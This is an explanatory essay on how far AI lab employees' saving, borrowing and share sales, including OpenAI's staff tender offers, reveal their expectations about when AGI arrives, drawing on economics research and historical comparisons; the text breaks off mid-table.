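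People may also want to save just as much despite growth if AI invents things worth saving for, such as cures for ageing. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". According to the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper accepts that interest rates might stay flat or fall if growth brings an increasing variety of goods, or if consumers don't look far ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish still think that expecting AGI usually raises rates.

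### What have bond investors done?

The rise in real interest rates since the pandemic may not mean that investors have come to expect AGI soon. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) used four daily estimates of the long-run real interest rate and added up their changes in the three days around each piece of major AI news. Many estimates of the rate had risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but each of the four fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch called the rest a puzzle.

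Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined the same kind of reaction in more detail, tracking US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it, and it falls when investors bid the price up. Yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

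To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls in yields as large as the real ones were rare (p = 0.039, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested). Over 30 days on either side, they were more common (p = 0.132). They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, and yields did not change significantly around the 13 that pushed it back.

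Under the Ramsey rule, the natural reading is that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or made them less worried about extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which introduced the 2025 version of the paper, answered its title question with "No". But in Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the slower-growth reading would mean that each release cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of improving AI made investors expect growth to be that much slower.

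In their July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi gave more weight to other explanations, including Maresca's worried workers. Another possibility is that AI will create many rich people who save most of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors take transformative AI seriously, because its arrival seems to move the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI. They did not claim to know what investors expect it to do.

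Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, give a reason unrelated to how much people save. Faster growth brings the US government much more tax revenue but hardly changes its spending, so its debt becomes safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, since the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell when labs released closed models and rose when they released open ones, which anyone can download. That would make sense if investors cared about who will own the gains from AI as well as how large they will be.

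Interest rates are poor evidence that investors have dismissed AGI, but there is no sign that investors collectively expect a rapid boom. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin explains why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares current rates with those of the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and concludes that real rates are lower than they should be if AI is about to cause another lasting boom. A lab employee with a short timeline and an optimistic view of growth probably disagrees with the bond market and could bet against it.

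### Borrowing

Chow and his co-authors give the extreme example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and who can borrow $10 at no interest. They will have to repay it only if humanity survives, so the expected repayment is $5. Borrowing would still be attractive at any interest rate below 100%.

For an ordinary person, a mortgage is the best chance to borrow money they expect never to fully repay. Someone who takes out a 30-year loan in 2026 and expects money to become useless by 2031 expects to make only five years of payments. That person should want the largest and longest mortgage available, and should not pay it off early. Some AI workers do the reverse and sell stock to pay off their houses, according to their wealth adviser. Their choice fits a fear of losing wages better than a belief that money will soon be useless, though many people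 simply dislike debt.

A more direct bet is to short government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If long-term interest rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and a short seller would gain about that much. Chow and his co-authors report that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has written publicly that he is or was short 30-year US government bonds.

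Even this trade is an imperfect test of belief in AGI. The 30-year real rate rose by about two points during 2022, and the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, so short sellers made money without anyone changing their mind about AI. The bet also pays only if other investors come to expect AGI while money is still useful. And if yields keep falling when labs release better models, a short seller could be right about AI progress and lose money because of it. Someone with a short timeline might reasonably avoid the trade.

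### AI shares

Shares in AI companies should pay well if AGI arrives, but they are worth buying only if the money will still be useful. How much to buy also depends on how likely AGI is. Suppose a share's price will triple if AGI arrives within five years and halve if it does not. At a 20% chance of AGI, the share earns nothing on average. With log utility, someone who puts the chance at 30% should hold a quarter of their savings in the share and the rest in cash, and someone who puts it at 50% should hold three-quarters in the share.

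But suppose the person who says 50% also thinks money will be useless in half of the futures with AGI. AGI then accounts for only a third of the futures in which money matters, so they should hold a third of their savings in the share. If money will be useless in every future with AGI, they should hold none of the share, because it pays out only when money is useless. They might still buy some to sell before AGI arrives.

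Real share prices may not rise even if AGI goes well, since higher interest rates could outweigh the growth in dividends, as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* points out. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the simpler view that shares in AGI and its inputs would be expensive, and shares in companies it could replace would be cheap. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much differently around AI releases than around random dates, so the news seems to have affected bonds more reliably than shares.

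Lab staff already hold a lot of stock in one AI company, so they might want to sell some to spread their risk even if they expect AGI soon.

### Spending and giving early

People who expect to die soon have a reason to travel and enjoy themselves now. Denkenberger argues that people who expect AGI to go well should not rush, because most of the things they want to do will be easier and cheaper afterwards. A lab employee who takes an expensive trip round the world in 2026 might be pessimistic about AGI or might like travelling.

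Denkenberger would prefer people to donate the money they don't put into pensions while it can still make a difference, for example by reducing extinction risk or global poverty. Short timelines also affect which charities are worth supporting. A campaign that persuades companies to promise better treatment of animals by some distant date may achieve nothing if AGI changes the world first. Chow and his co-authors would go further and consider borrowing to pay for AI safety work now, which they call "impatient philanthropy". They contrast it with Philip Trammell's argument that donors who care equally about all generations should invest for a long time and give away more later.

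Someone who expects owners to gain lasting power from AGI has a reason to delay donating, because they might be able to do much more with their capital afterwards. But waiting is a mistake if AI safety work has to happen before AGI to be useful. People with the same timeline could therefore give away everything now or nothing for years, depending partly on how much faith they have in property rights.

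The table shows what someone would do with their money if they held each expectation confidently. Most people hold several of these expectations at once, so their best plan would be a mixture.

| What the person expects | Saving | Debt | AI shares | Spending and giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI for decades | Ordinary | Ordinary | A small part of a broad fund | Ordinary |
| AGI soon, then abundance | Less, especially in pensions | More, with late repayment | Few, unless they can sell before AGI | Postpone luxuries that will become cheap; give soon to people in need |
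| AGI soon, then death or loss of control | Less, especially in pensions | More, with late repayment | Few, unless they can sell before AGI | Spend soon, or give soon to safety work |
| AGI soon, wages collapse and owners keep their property | Much more | Only to buy assets | Many | Spend little; perhaps give later |
| AGI soon, but the economy changes slowly | Ordinary, plus a reserve in case of job loss | Ordinary | Some, if current prices understate AI's prospects | Ordinary |

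## How much can a financial choice tell us about a belief?

When a lab employee sells shares or skips a pension, how much an outsider can infer about a belief depends on how often people without that belief make the same choice. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the choice if the person holds the belief, divided by its probability if they do not. A ratio above 1 supports the belief, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the choice is no evidence either way.

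### Two invented cases

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee has a short timeline, or odds of 1 to 1. The employee then sells shares in a company tender offer, where 90% of people with short timelines and 95% of everyone else would have sold. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds become 0.95 to 1 and the probability falls from 50% to about 49%. The outsider has learned almost nothing, even if the sale was worth millions of dollars.

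Now suppose the employer offers to match pension contributions and the employee refuses. If 10% of people with short timelines would refuse and 1% of others would, the ratio is 10 and the probability that the employee has short timelines rises from 50% to about 91%. The refusal may have cost only a few thousand dollars, but it is much better evidence than the sale because so few people without short timelines would do it.

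Refusals would be rare, however. In a company of 1,000 people, half of them with short timelines, 50 people with short timelines and 5 others would refuse the match. Of the 945 people who accepted it, 450, or about 48%, would have short timelines. A journalist who concluded from the high acceptance rate that nearly everyone doubted AGI was near would be wrong about almost half of those who accepted.

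The answer also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. An outsider who started at a 10% chance that the employee had a short timeline would end up at about 53% after the refusal. The guess about how many other people would refuse the match matters too. If 5% would, perhaps because they are in debt and need the cash, the ratio drops from 10 to 2, and someone who started at 50% should end up at 67%.

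Two choices can be stronger evidence than one. If an employee made two unrelated choices, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, even odds would become 100 to 1. But one person's choices usually share causes. An employee who refuses a pension match and also borrows heavily may be short of money, in which case the borrowing adds little to what the refusal already showed.

The 10% figure may also hide differences among believers. Suppose half of them fear for their wages and would never refuse a match, while the other half expect money to become useless, and a fifth of that half would refuse. Then 10% of all believers refuse, as in the example. But a refusal is now evidence of two beliefs together, that AGI is near and that money will stop mattering, and it can never identify the believers who fear for their wages.

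An outsider has to guess all these percentages for AI lab staff. Researchers who studied other groups had better information, and their results give some idea of when such guesses are likely to be accurate.

### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011. Before that day, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (*The economics of faith*, 2016) gave members of a group that believed the prophecy a choice between money paid before 21 May and money paid after it, and varied the amounts. They believe they were the first to use real payments to measure religious beliefs.

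Suppose the choice is between $5 before the date and $500 a few weeks later. Someone who cares only about the money should take the $5 only if they think there is less than a 1% chance that the $500 will be of any use. Almost anyone else would wait a few weeks for a hundred times as much. If 90% of sincere believers and 1% of other people would take the early money, the likelihood ratio is 90.

Augenblick and his colleagues varied the prizes because people might hold a religious belief partly for what it gives them. They start from Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the reward is enormous if God exists and little is lost if he does not. Someone who believes for reasons like these might stop acting on the belief when doing so becomes expensive. Changing the prizes made no real difference to the group members' choices, and those choices suggested that their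 beliefs were extreme and sincere.

The test was imperfect because a member with private doubts might still have taken the early money to avoid appearing disloyal, but it had few other weaknesses. The prophecy gave an exact day, the payments fell on either side of it, and the decision to wait a few weeks for a much larger sum does not normally depend on tax, children or old age.

The same offer would reveal almost nothing about an AI engineer's AGI timeline. A five-year timeline implies about a 13% chance of AGI per year, but only about 1% over four weeks. Even if AGI were certain to make money useless, an engineer with that timeline should prefer $5.06 in four weeks to $5 today.

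If a catastrophe is equally likely every year, fear of it has the same effect on these choices as ordinary impatience. At a 13% risk each year, the engineer should want $115 next year in place of $100 now, $132 in two years or $200 in five. A colleague who never thinks about AI but values next year's money 13% less than this year's would ask for the same amounts. Camping's followers were easy to tell apart from impatient people because their whole risk fell on one day.

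### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is closer to fear of AGI, because it is a belief in a possible catastrophe with no set date. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, suggested that when the threat grows, Americans expect to have less time ahead of them and become less willing to put off spending. He tested this by adding a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting how much Americans save. He tried several measures, including the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves towards midnight when it thinks the danger has grown.

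The results suggested that fear reduces saving, but a single country's history is weak evidence for this because international tension tends to change at the same time as other things that affect saving. In the early 1980s, for example, the Cold War was worsening while Americans also faced a severe recession and very high interest rates.

Comparing countries has a similar weakness. Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) covered nineteen countries. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, Americans had long had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates in the industrialised world. But Americans also had different pensions, taxes and access to credit, and nineteen countries are too few to separate all these influences. The research supported the link between expecting nuclear war and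 saving less, "but not conclusively", according to the summary.

Surveys of individuals get around some of these problems, since people in the same country face the same interest rates. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. Fear was also linked to changes in how much people saved and to their plans for future saving. The relationship remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

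This is the best evidence among the four cases that an undated fear can affect ordinary saving. However, a link that is statistically reliable across a population can still be of little use for judging one person. Suppose that 60% of frightened people save and 70% of others do. A large survey would easily detect that substantial difference. But an outsider who thought someone was 50% likely to be frightened would only lower that estimate to 46% on learning that the person saves (a likelihood ratio of 0.86).

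It is also hard to know how much people mean by the probabilities they give in surveys. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war in the next ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. The difference may come partly from the wording, since a world war need not be nuclear, although most Americans thought any major war would be. In local surveys, people in Pittsburgh on average put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two.

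Whichever figure is right, people did surprisingly little about the danger. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. From this and their estimates of how likely a war was, Fiske calculated that they gave themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in one. She compares them to a friend with cancer who was given similar odds and carried on with her normal life. Most people did not write to politicians, sign petitions or give money to antinuclear groups.

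She offers some reasons for this. People rarely thought about nuclear war, and they pictured it abstractly, as ruined buildings more than dead relatives. They also showed no sign of expecting their own actions to have any effect, and most people take little part in politics anyway. Those who did react could draw opposite conclusions from the same belief. In one study she describes, some people thought the danger justified enjoying themselves now, while others thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

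Lab staff are probably more likely than Fiske's subjects to act on what they believe. They work on AI every day, so they are less likely to forget about it, and saving less for retirement would benefit them personally even if nobody else did the same. Still, millions of Americans in the 1980s expected a catastrophe and carried on much as before, so a person who saves normally may still sincerely expect one.

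Later research doesn't settle how large the effect on behaviour is. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched for studies since the end of the Cold War and kept 256 of 18,505 results. They found renewed interest in the subject, but the work was still mostly one-off studies, with only some signs of a coordinated field. Applying a percentage from this literature to engineers in San Francisco would be rash.

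### Executives who keep their options too long

Company executives are a closer comparison to lab staff, because much of their wealth is in their employer's shares. Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy a share at $20 and the price is now $60. She can use the option, sell the share and put the $40, less tax, into something safer. An outside investor who owned the option might prefer to wait, because the price could rise further and the option limits the loss if it falls. But the chief executive generally can't sell the option itself, and her salary and reputation also depend on the company, so she has a good reason to take the $40 early. If she still waits for years, she probably expects the shares to do very well.

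Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, used this reasoning to study the chief executives of Forbes 500 companies. They classified executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure to their own company's risk. Some executives held their options until expiry and typically ended up with less than a diversified portfolio would have given them, so it is unlikely that they held on because of accurate inside information.

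Malmendier and Tate then checked their interpretation of these private choices against how the executives ran their companies. An overconfident executive should overestimate the returns on new projects and think outside investors undervalue the company, which makes raising money from them seem too expensive. The company should therefore invest too much when it has plenty of cash and cut back when it would need outside finance. Malmendier and Tate found that investment did depend significantly more on cash flow under overconfident executives, particularly in companies that relied on issuing shares. Executives could habitually hold options for many reasons, but few of those reasons would also lead to this pattern of investment.

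Holding options for too long became the most common measure of executives' overconfidence, according to Malmendier and Tate (2015). *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compares this measure with detailed personality assessments and finds that executives who hold their options for too long have many of the traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence. They also have lower general ability on average. The first finding supports the measure, but the second means that some of these executives may just be managing their own money badly.

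The studies of executives had two advantages that observers of AI staff mostly lack. Malmendier and Tate could see the same person repeatedly pass up the chance to diversify, and they could compare this with a second kind of behaviour. Even then, they learned about confidence in one company, and an executive can be very optimistic about next year's sales without having any view on AGI.

### What employees' trades predict

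Ordinary employees exercise their options for many reasons, but their combined decisions may still contain information. Huddart and Lang examined the option exercises of more than 50,000 employees at seven corporations in *Information distribution within firms*. After allowing for other influences on exercise, they found that shares returned 10% more over the next six months when few employees had exercised options than when many had. Junior employees' decisions predicted returns at least as well as those of senior staff. *What's the Buzz* (2001), an early press report on the research, noted that companies do not have to report this information to the market, and suggested that their finance managers could watch junior staff for clues about the share price.

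Financial choices that are weak evidence individually can be strong evidence when added up across many employees. Suppose 10% of employees exercise options in a normal month and 12% do in a month when staff sense trouble. For one employee the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so learning that she exercised would move a finance manager from a 50% to a 55% belief that the employee sensed trouble. Among 10,000 employees, the manager would expect 1,000 exercises in a normal month and 1,200 in a bad one. If employees decide independently, chance rarely moves the normal figure by more than about 60, so 1,200 exercises would be very strong evidence that staff sensed trouble.

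However, employees don't decide independently. A jump in the share price, a bonus date or the end of the tax year affects thousands of them at once, and a larger sample doesn't average out a motive they all share. Huddart and Lang had to adjust for such influences before they found anything. An unadjusted total, such as the amount staff sold in a single tender offer, is much harder to interpret.

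Kasznik's *Discussion of Information Distribution Within Firms* objected that Huddart and Lang had not directly linked employees' decisions to any private information. Kasznik also thought their results conflicted with earlier studies in ways they had not explained, and found it surprising that senior staff knew no more than junior staff. Carpenter and Remmers had studied option exercises by corporate insiders, found little sign of good timing in the 1990s, and concluded that insiders mostly wanted to diversify or needed cash. Presentation slides titled *Do non-executive employees have information?* add that option exercises are a noisy signal because many employees keep the shares they receive. The slides also cite two studies in which workplace pension contributions did not predict returns, even though the contributors presumably knew as much as employees who exercised options.

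*Insider trading with options* (Vacca, 2026) answers part of Kasznik's objection. Vacca used Finnish records from 1995 to 2014 to identify more than 40,000 employees, and looked for those who had bought call options on their employer's shares with their own money. A call option pays out if the share price rises far enough. Employees already depend on their company for their wages, so it would be strange for them to bet on its share price as well without some reason for confidence.

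Vacca found 4,091 such purchases by 890 people at 43 companies. In the week after a purchase, the company's shares beat the market by 0.64 percentage points on average. For purchases just before an earnings announcement, the figure was about 1.5 points. Purchases also clustered in the days before other major good news, but not before bad news. To check whether these people were simply skilled traders, Vacca looked at the options they bought on other companies. Those purchases predicted nothing, and neither did purchases by former employees.

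Most of the purchases came from rank-and-file staff, which makes Huddart and Lang's most surprising finding look more plausible. Only about 2% of the employees made the bet, and their choices were informative because so few people without good news had a reason to make it. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the pension match. Even these employees had mixed motives, since Vacca found that habit and familiarity with the stock market helped to predict who bought the options.

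Employees who invest heavily in their own company for the long term often do worse than they would by diversifying. Vacca cites a study estimating that Taiwanese employees lose 5% a year this way. They may hold the shares out of loyalty, or because they feel safer with a company they know, so a large holding does not show that an employee has good information about the company.

### Why people with different beliefs choose alike

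Any motive that believers and sceptics share can push the likelihood ratio towards 1. Habit can do this, depending on what happens to employees who do nothing. Suppose 60% of employees never look at their pension forms, whatever they think about AGI. If the company enrols everyone automatically, those people all get the employer's match, and anyone who leaves the scheme has done so deliberately. If employees must fill in a form to join, the 60% go without the match. Another 10% of believers and 1% of others would refuse on purpose, so 70% of believers and 61% of others go without it. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.15, and the outsider's estimate rises only from 50% to 53%. A journalist who learns that an engineer has no pension therefore needs to know whether the company enrols staff automatically.

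Taxes can determine when people sell shares, whatever they believe. The top US federal tax rate on gains is 37% for shares held for a year or less and 20% for shares held longer. Someone taxed at these rates with a $100 gain after eleven months could keep $63 by selling at once or $80 by waiting just over a month. Even an engineer who thinks there is a 13% chance each year that money will become useless would put the chance for the next month at only about 1%, so she should wait for the lower rate just as a sceptic would.

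When family members share finances, it is unclear whose belief a choice reflects. An engineer who puts 60% on AGI within five years may share a bank account with someone who puts it at 5%. If they give both views equal weight, they will save as if the probability were about 33%, and a reporter who sees only their savings would conclude that the engineer doesn't have a short timeline. Parents also have to consider what happens to their children if the forecast is wrong, and many would rather accept a lower standard of living themselves than risk one for their children.

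People who are fairly confident that AGI is near may also save a good deal in case they are wrong, which makes them look like sceptics. An engineer who saves needlessly misses some holidays and a nicer kitchen, but one who doesn't save and is wrong about AGI could be poor for decades.

Finally, the likelihood ratio sorts people into those who have a short timeline and those who don't, although their confidence varies by degree. It would separate an engineer who sees a 55% chance of AGI arriving soon from a colleague who sees a 45% chance. If both were sure that AGI would make money useless, then in the simple model of saving with no other income, the engineer would save 31% of her wealth and the colleague 35%. Differences in age, rent and temperament would easily hide a gap that small. In the same model, someone who was 99% sure, as Camping's followers seem to have been, would save 1%.

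## Does selling shares show that lab staff doubt AGI is near?

Current and former OpenAI employees have sold about $16 billion of shares since late 2024. These sales are weak evidence about their timelines. Staff who thought their company was a few years from building AGI would seem to have a good reason to keep their shares, but people whose wealth is mostly in one company should usually sell some of it, however optimistic they are. AGI could also arrive without making that company's shareholders rich. The sales might be stronger evidence if we knew what fraction of their sellable shares each person sold.

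### What OpenAI's staff have sold

In late 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal had nearly closed when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November. By that Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price, according to The Information. By that night the deal looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman back. The weekend showed OpenAI's staff that a chance to sell could disappear suddenly, which gave them a reason to sell when they can, regardless of how soon they expect AGI.

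SoftBank's December 2024 offer was $210 a share, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees, but Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* that only about 400 current and former staff met the two-year rule. Each could sell up to $10 million. Together they had $2 billion of eligible stock, but SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. If staff offered more than that, current staff would go first, and former staff could count on selling only $2 million each. 李, in *IPO前再套现*, puts the 2024 sale at about $1.5 billion. If that is right, staff sold about three-quarters of their eligible stock, and the total was close enough to SoftBank's limit that some may have wanted to sell more.

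SoftBank bought another $1 billion of employees' shares in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). By October, a group including Thrive, SoftBank and the fund manager T. Rowe Price was buying shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Anyone who sold at the lower price missed a gain of up to two-thirds.

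More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares in OpenAI's October deal. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged at most $8.3 million each. OpenAI had raised the cap from $10 million per person because investors asked it to. Under the old cap, the 75 could have sold only $750 million, so they could sell the other $1.5 billion only because investors wanted more shares.

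Reports differ on the price. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026), another summary of the Journal's report, says the deal valued OpenAI at around $400 billion. Bloomberg and CNBC both reported $500 billion when the deal closed, each citing a person familiar with it. Their figure is more likely to be right because it also matches the price Bloomberg reported during the negotiations.

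OpenAI staff sold less stock than the company allowed. The limit was more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg (Ghaffary, 2025). A CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025) puts it at $10.3 billion. By that figure, staff sold about 64% of the limit and left $3.7 billion unsold. People inside OpenAI saw this as a vote of confidence in the company. But OpenAI had originally planned a limit of $6 billion. If it had kept that limit and staff had wanted to sell just as much, reporters would have written that staff wanted to sell more than they could.

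A higher personal cap can also reduce the percentage of the permitted amount that employees sell, without anyone becoming more confident. Suppose an employee with $30 million of shares wants $10 million in cash. With the same plans and the same view of the company, she would sell everything she is allowed to under a $10 million cap, but only a third of it under a $30 million cap.

In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from its own staff at a valuation of $852 billion. It had been planning the purchase since its $122 billion funding round in March, which valued the company at roughly the same amount. By November investors were valuing it at $1.25 trillion, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI arrin vlerësimin marramendës prej 1.25 trilion dollarësh*. Excluding the new money in that valuation, staff who sold in August missed a paper gain of about 40%.

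| Date | Buyer | Value of OpenAI | Limit per person | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Group led by Thrive | $86 billion (planned) | Unknown | Unknown |
| December 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | $10 million | About $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | SoftBank | $300 billion | Unknown | $1 billion |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank and others | $500 billion | $30 million | $6.6 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | Unknown | About $7 billion |

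The August purchase is the latest reported sale. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) but has not listed yet. Friar told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing (ПРАЙМ, *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году*, 2026). By December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. Staff who declined the August offer therefore faced a wait of many months and could not know how long it would be.

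### xAI and SpaceX

Musk's companies have disclosed less about what their staff sell. In June 2025 xAI launched a $300 million sale of staff shares at a valuation of $113 billion, according to The Irish Times (2025). That valuation came from a deal in March between two companies Musk controlled, when xAI took over his social network X. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. About two dozen investors put in $250 million, according to a New York Times report cited by Shanthi M (2025) in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Snags Backing From Dozens Of PE Investors*.

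The xAI sale was for about 0.3% of the company, while OpenAI's staff sold about 1.3% of theirs that October. xAI was about two years old, so many of its staff probably had few vested shares to sell, and the smaller sale doesn't mean they had more faith in AGI.

SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and released insiders from their lock-up in stages. On 6 August they could sell the first 20% of their eligible shares, according to Mint's *SpaceX's lockup expiry tomorrow could trigger record insider selling* (2026). That came to as many as 911.5 million shares, worth about $100 billion. They could have sold another 10% if the price had stayed at least 30% above the listing price for long enough, but it had not.

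Insiders could sell more than 900 million SpaceX shares once they unlocked, but how many they sold is unknown. The price rose 6% that day from an all-time low. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CNN that prices sometimes rise on such days because insiders sell less than investors expected, according to Scripps News' *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*. Bargain hunters could also have pushed the price up. Even a full list of sales would be hard to interpret, because the sellers included early investors and people who build rockets.

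### The case that sellers are doubters

Wanting a house or a safer portfolio explains selling a few million dollars of shares better than it explains selling $30 million. The average seller in October 2025 received about $11 million, enough for most people to live on for the rest of their lives. Seventy-five people sold $30 million each, the most they were allowed to sell. If they thought AGI was five years away and OpenAI was likely to build it, they gave up shares in what could be the most valuable company in history for money they had no obvious need for.

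A sceptic can add that selling looks strange in either of the futures that insiders describe. If AGI makes capital more important, an AI lab's shares are the capital to own. If AGI makes money useless, there is little point in swapping $30 million in shares for $30 million in a bank. Selling shares and putting the proceeds in an index fund makes most sense for someone who expects the next 30 years to be fairly ordinary.

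Someone who claims to be sure that money will be useless by 2031 and still sells shares to build up a pension probably doesn't believe that claim. But few people with short timelines are that certain, and even someone who is might sell to spend the money or give it away while it is still useful. Some of the October sellers put remaining shares into charitable accounts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

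The 75 people who sold the maximum are also hard to judge without knowing how much they owned. OpenAI shares had risen more than a hundredfold in seven years, so some early employees could have held hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. Selling $30 million would leave an employee who had $300 million of shares with 90% of them, but would leave one who had $31 million with almost none. The sceptical reading fits the second employee much better, yet both count equally among the 75.

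Companies can also arrange these sales to keep staff. Fortune (2025) described the October deal as designed to retain employees when Meta was offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Employees who can sell shares without leaving have less reason to accept such offers. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the combined sales by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion by June 2026, and included a description of tender offers as "just a release valve for liquidity". Sales could therefore be large in a year when rivals were competing hard for researchers, even if nobody's timeline had changed.

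OpenAI's valuation rose after every staff share sale from 2024 onwards. This is modest evidence that staff weren't selling because they privately knew progress had stalled. It is only modest because investors could have been wrong to pay more each time, and the sales all come from one company during one boom.

### How much of one company should a believer keep?

Suppose an employee has $10 million, all of it in her company's shares. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the shares will triple over the next five years and a 40% chance that they will lose 90% of their value. On average, each dollar in shares would become

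0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = $1.84

This is an excellent investment, and someone who cared only about the average would keep every share.

With log utility, she should sell more than half. If f is the fraction of her wealth that she keeps in shares, and the rest stays in cash, she should choose the f that maximises

0.6 × log(1 + 2f) + 0.4 × log(1 − 0.9f)

The best f is

0.6/0.9 − 0.4/2 ≈ 0.47

So she should keep about $4.7 million in shares and sell $5.3 million. If the shares triple, she will have $19.3 million instead of the $30 million she would have if she kept them all. If they crash, she will have $5.8 million instead of $1 million. Keeping all the shares is so risky that she should value it the same as $7.7 million in cash. Selling $5.3 million of them raises that to about $11.9 million.

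She should keep all her shares only if she thinks they have at least a 93% chance of tripling. Below 31%, she should sell them all. Between those two points, she should keep about 16 percentage points more of her wealth in shares for each extra ten points of confidence. If she is more cautious, so that doubling her wealth would make an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to her rather than half, she should keep only 23% of her wealth in shares.

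People who plan to give their money away could reasonably take more risk, because a charity's ten-millionth dollar may do almost as much good as its first. If they expect the shares to rise, they have a reason to keep more than 47%. Selling is therefore stronger evidence that someone doubts AGI is near if they intend to donate the money in ten years than if they want financial security.

The 47% applies to everything the employee owns. If she has another $5 million elsewhere, her total wealth is $15 million, so she should keep $7 million in shares and sell $3 million. A colleague with the same shares, the same forecast and $12 million elsewhere should sell nothing. An outsider who saw only the sales would think the two disagreed about the company.

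A rising share price should also lead to more selling. Suppose she sells $5.3 million, the shares triple and the company arranges another sale. She now has $14 million in shares and $5.3 million in cash. If she sees the same odds ahead, she should keep about $9 million in shares and sell another $5 million. Someone following this rule at a fast-growing company would sell repeatedly without becoming less optimistic. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between December 2024 and August 2026, although part of that was new money from investors. Repeated selling is therefore roughly what a careful believer would have done.

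None of these numbers depends directly on AGI. They depend on whether the shares triple, which is a different question. Three employees could answer it as follows:

| Employee | Chance of AGI in five years | Chance that shares triple if AGI arrives | Chance that shares triple if it does not | Overall chance that shares triple | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 80% | 65% | 40% | 60% | 47% |
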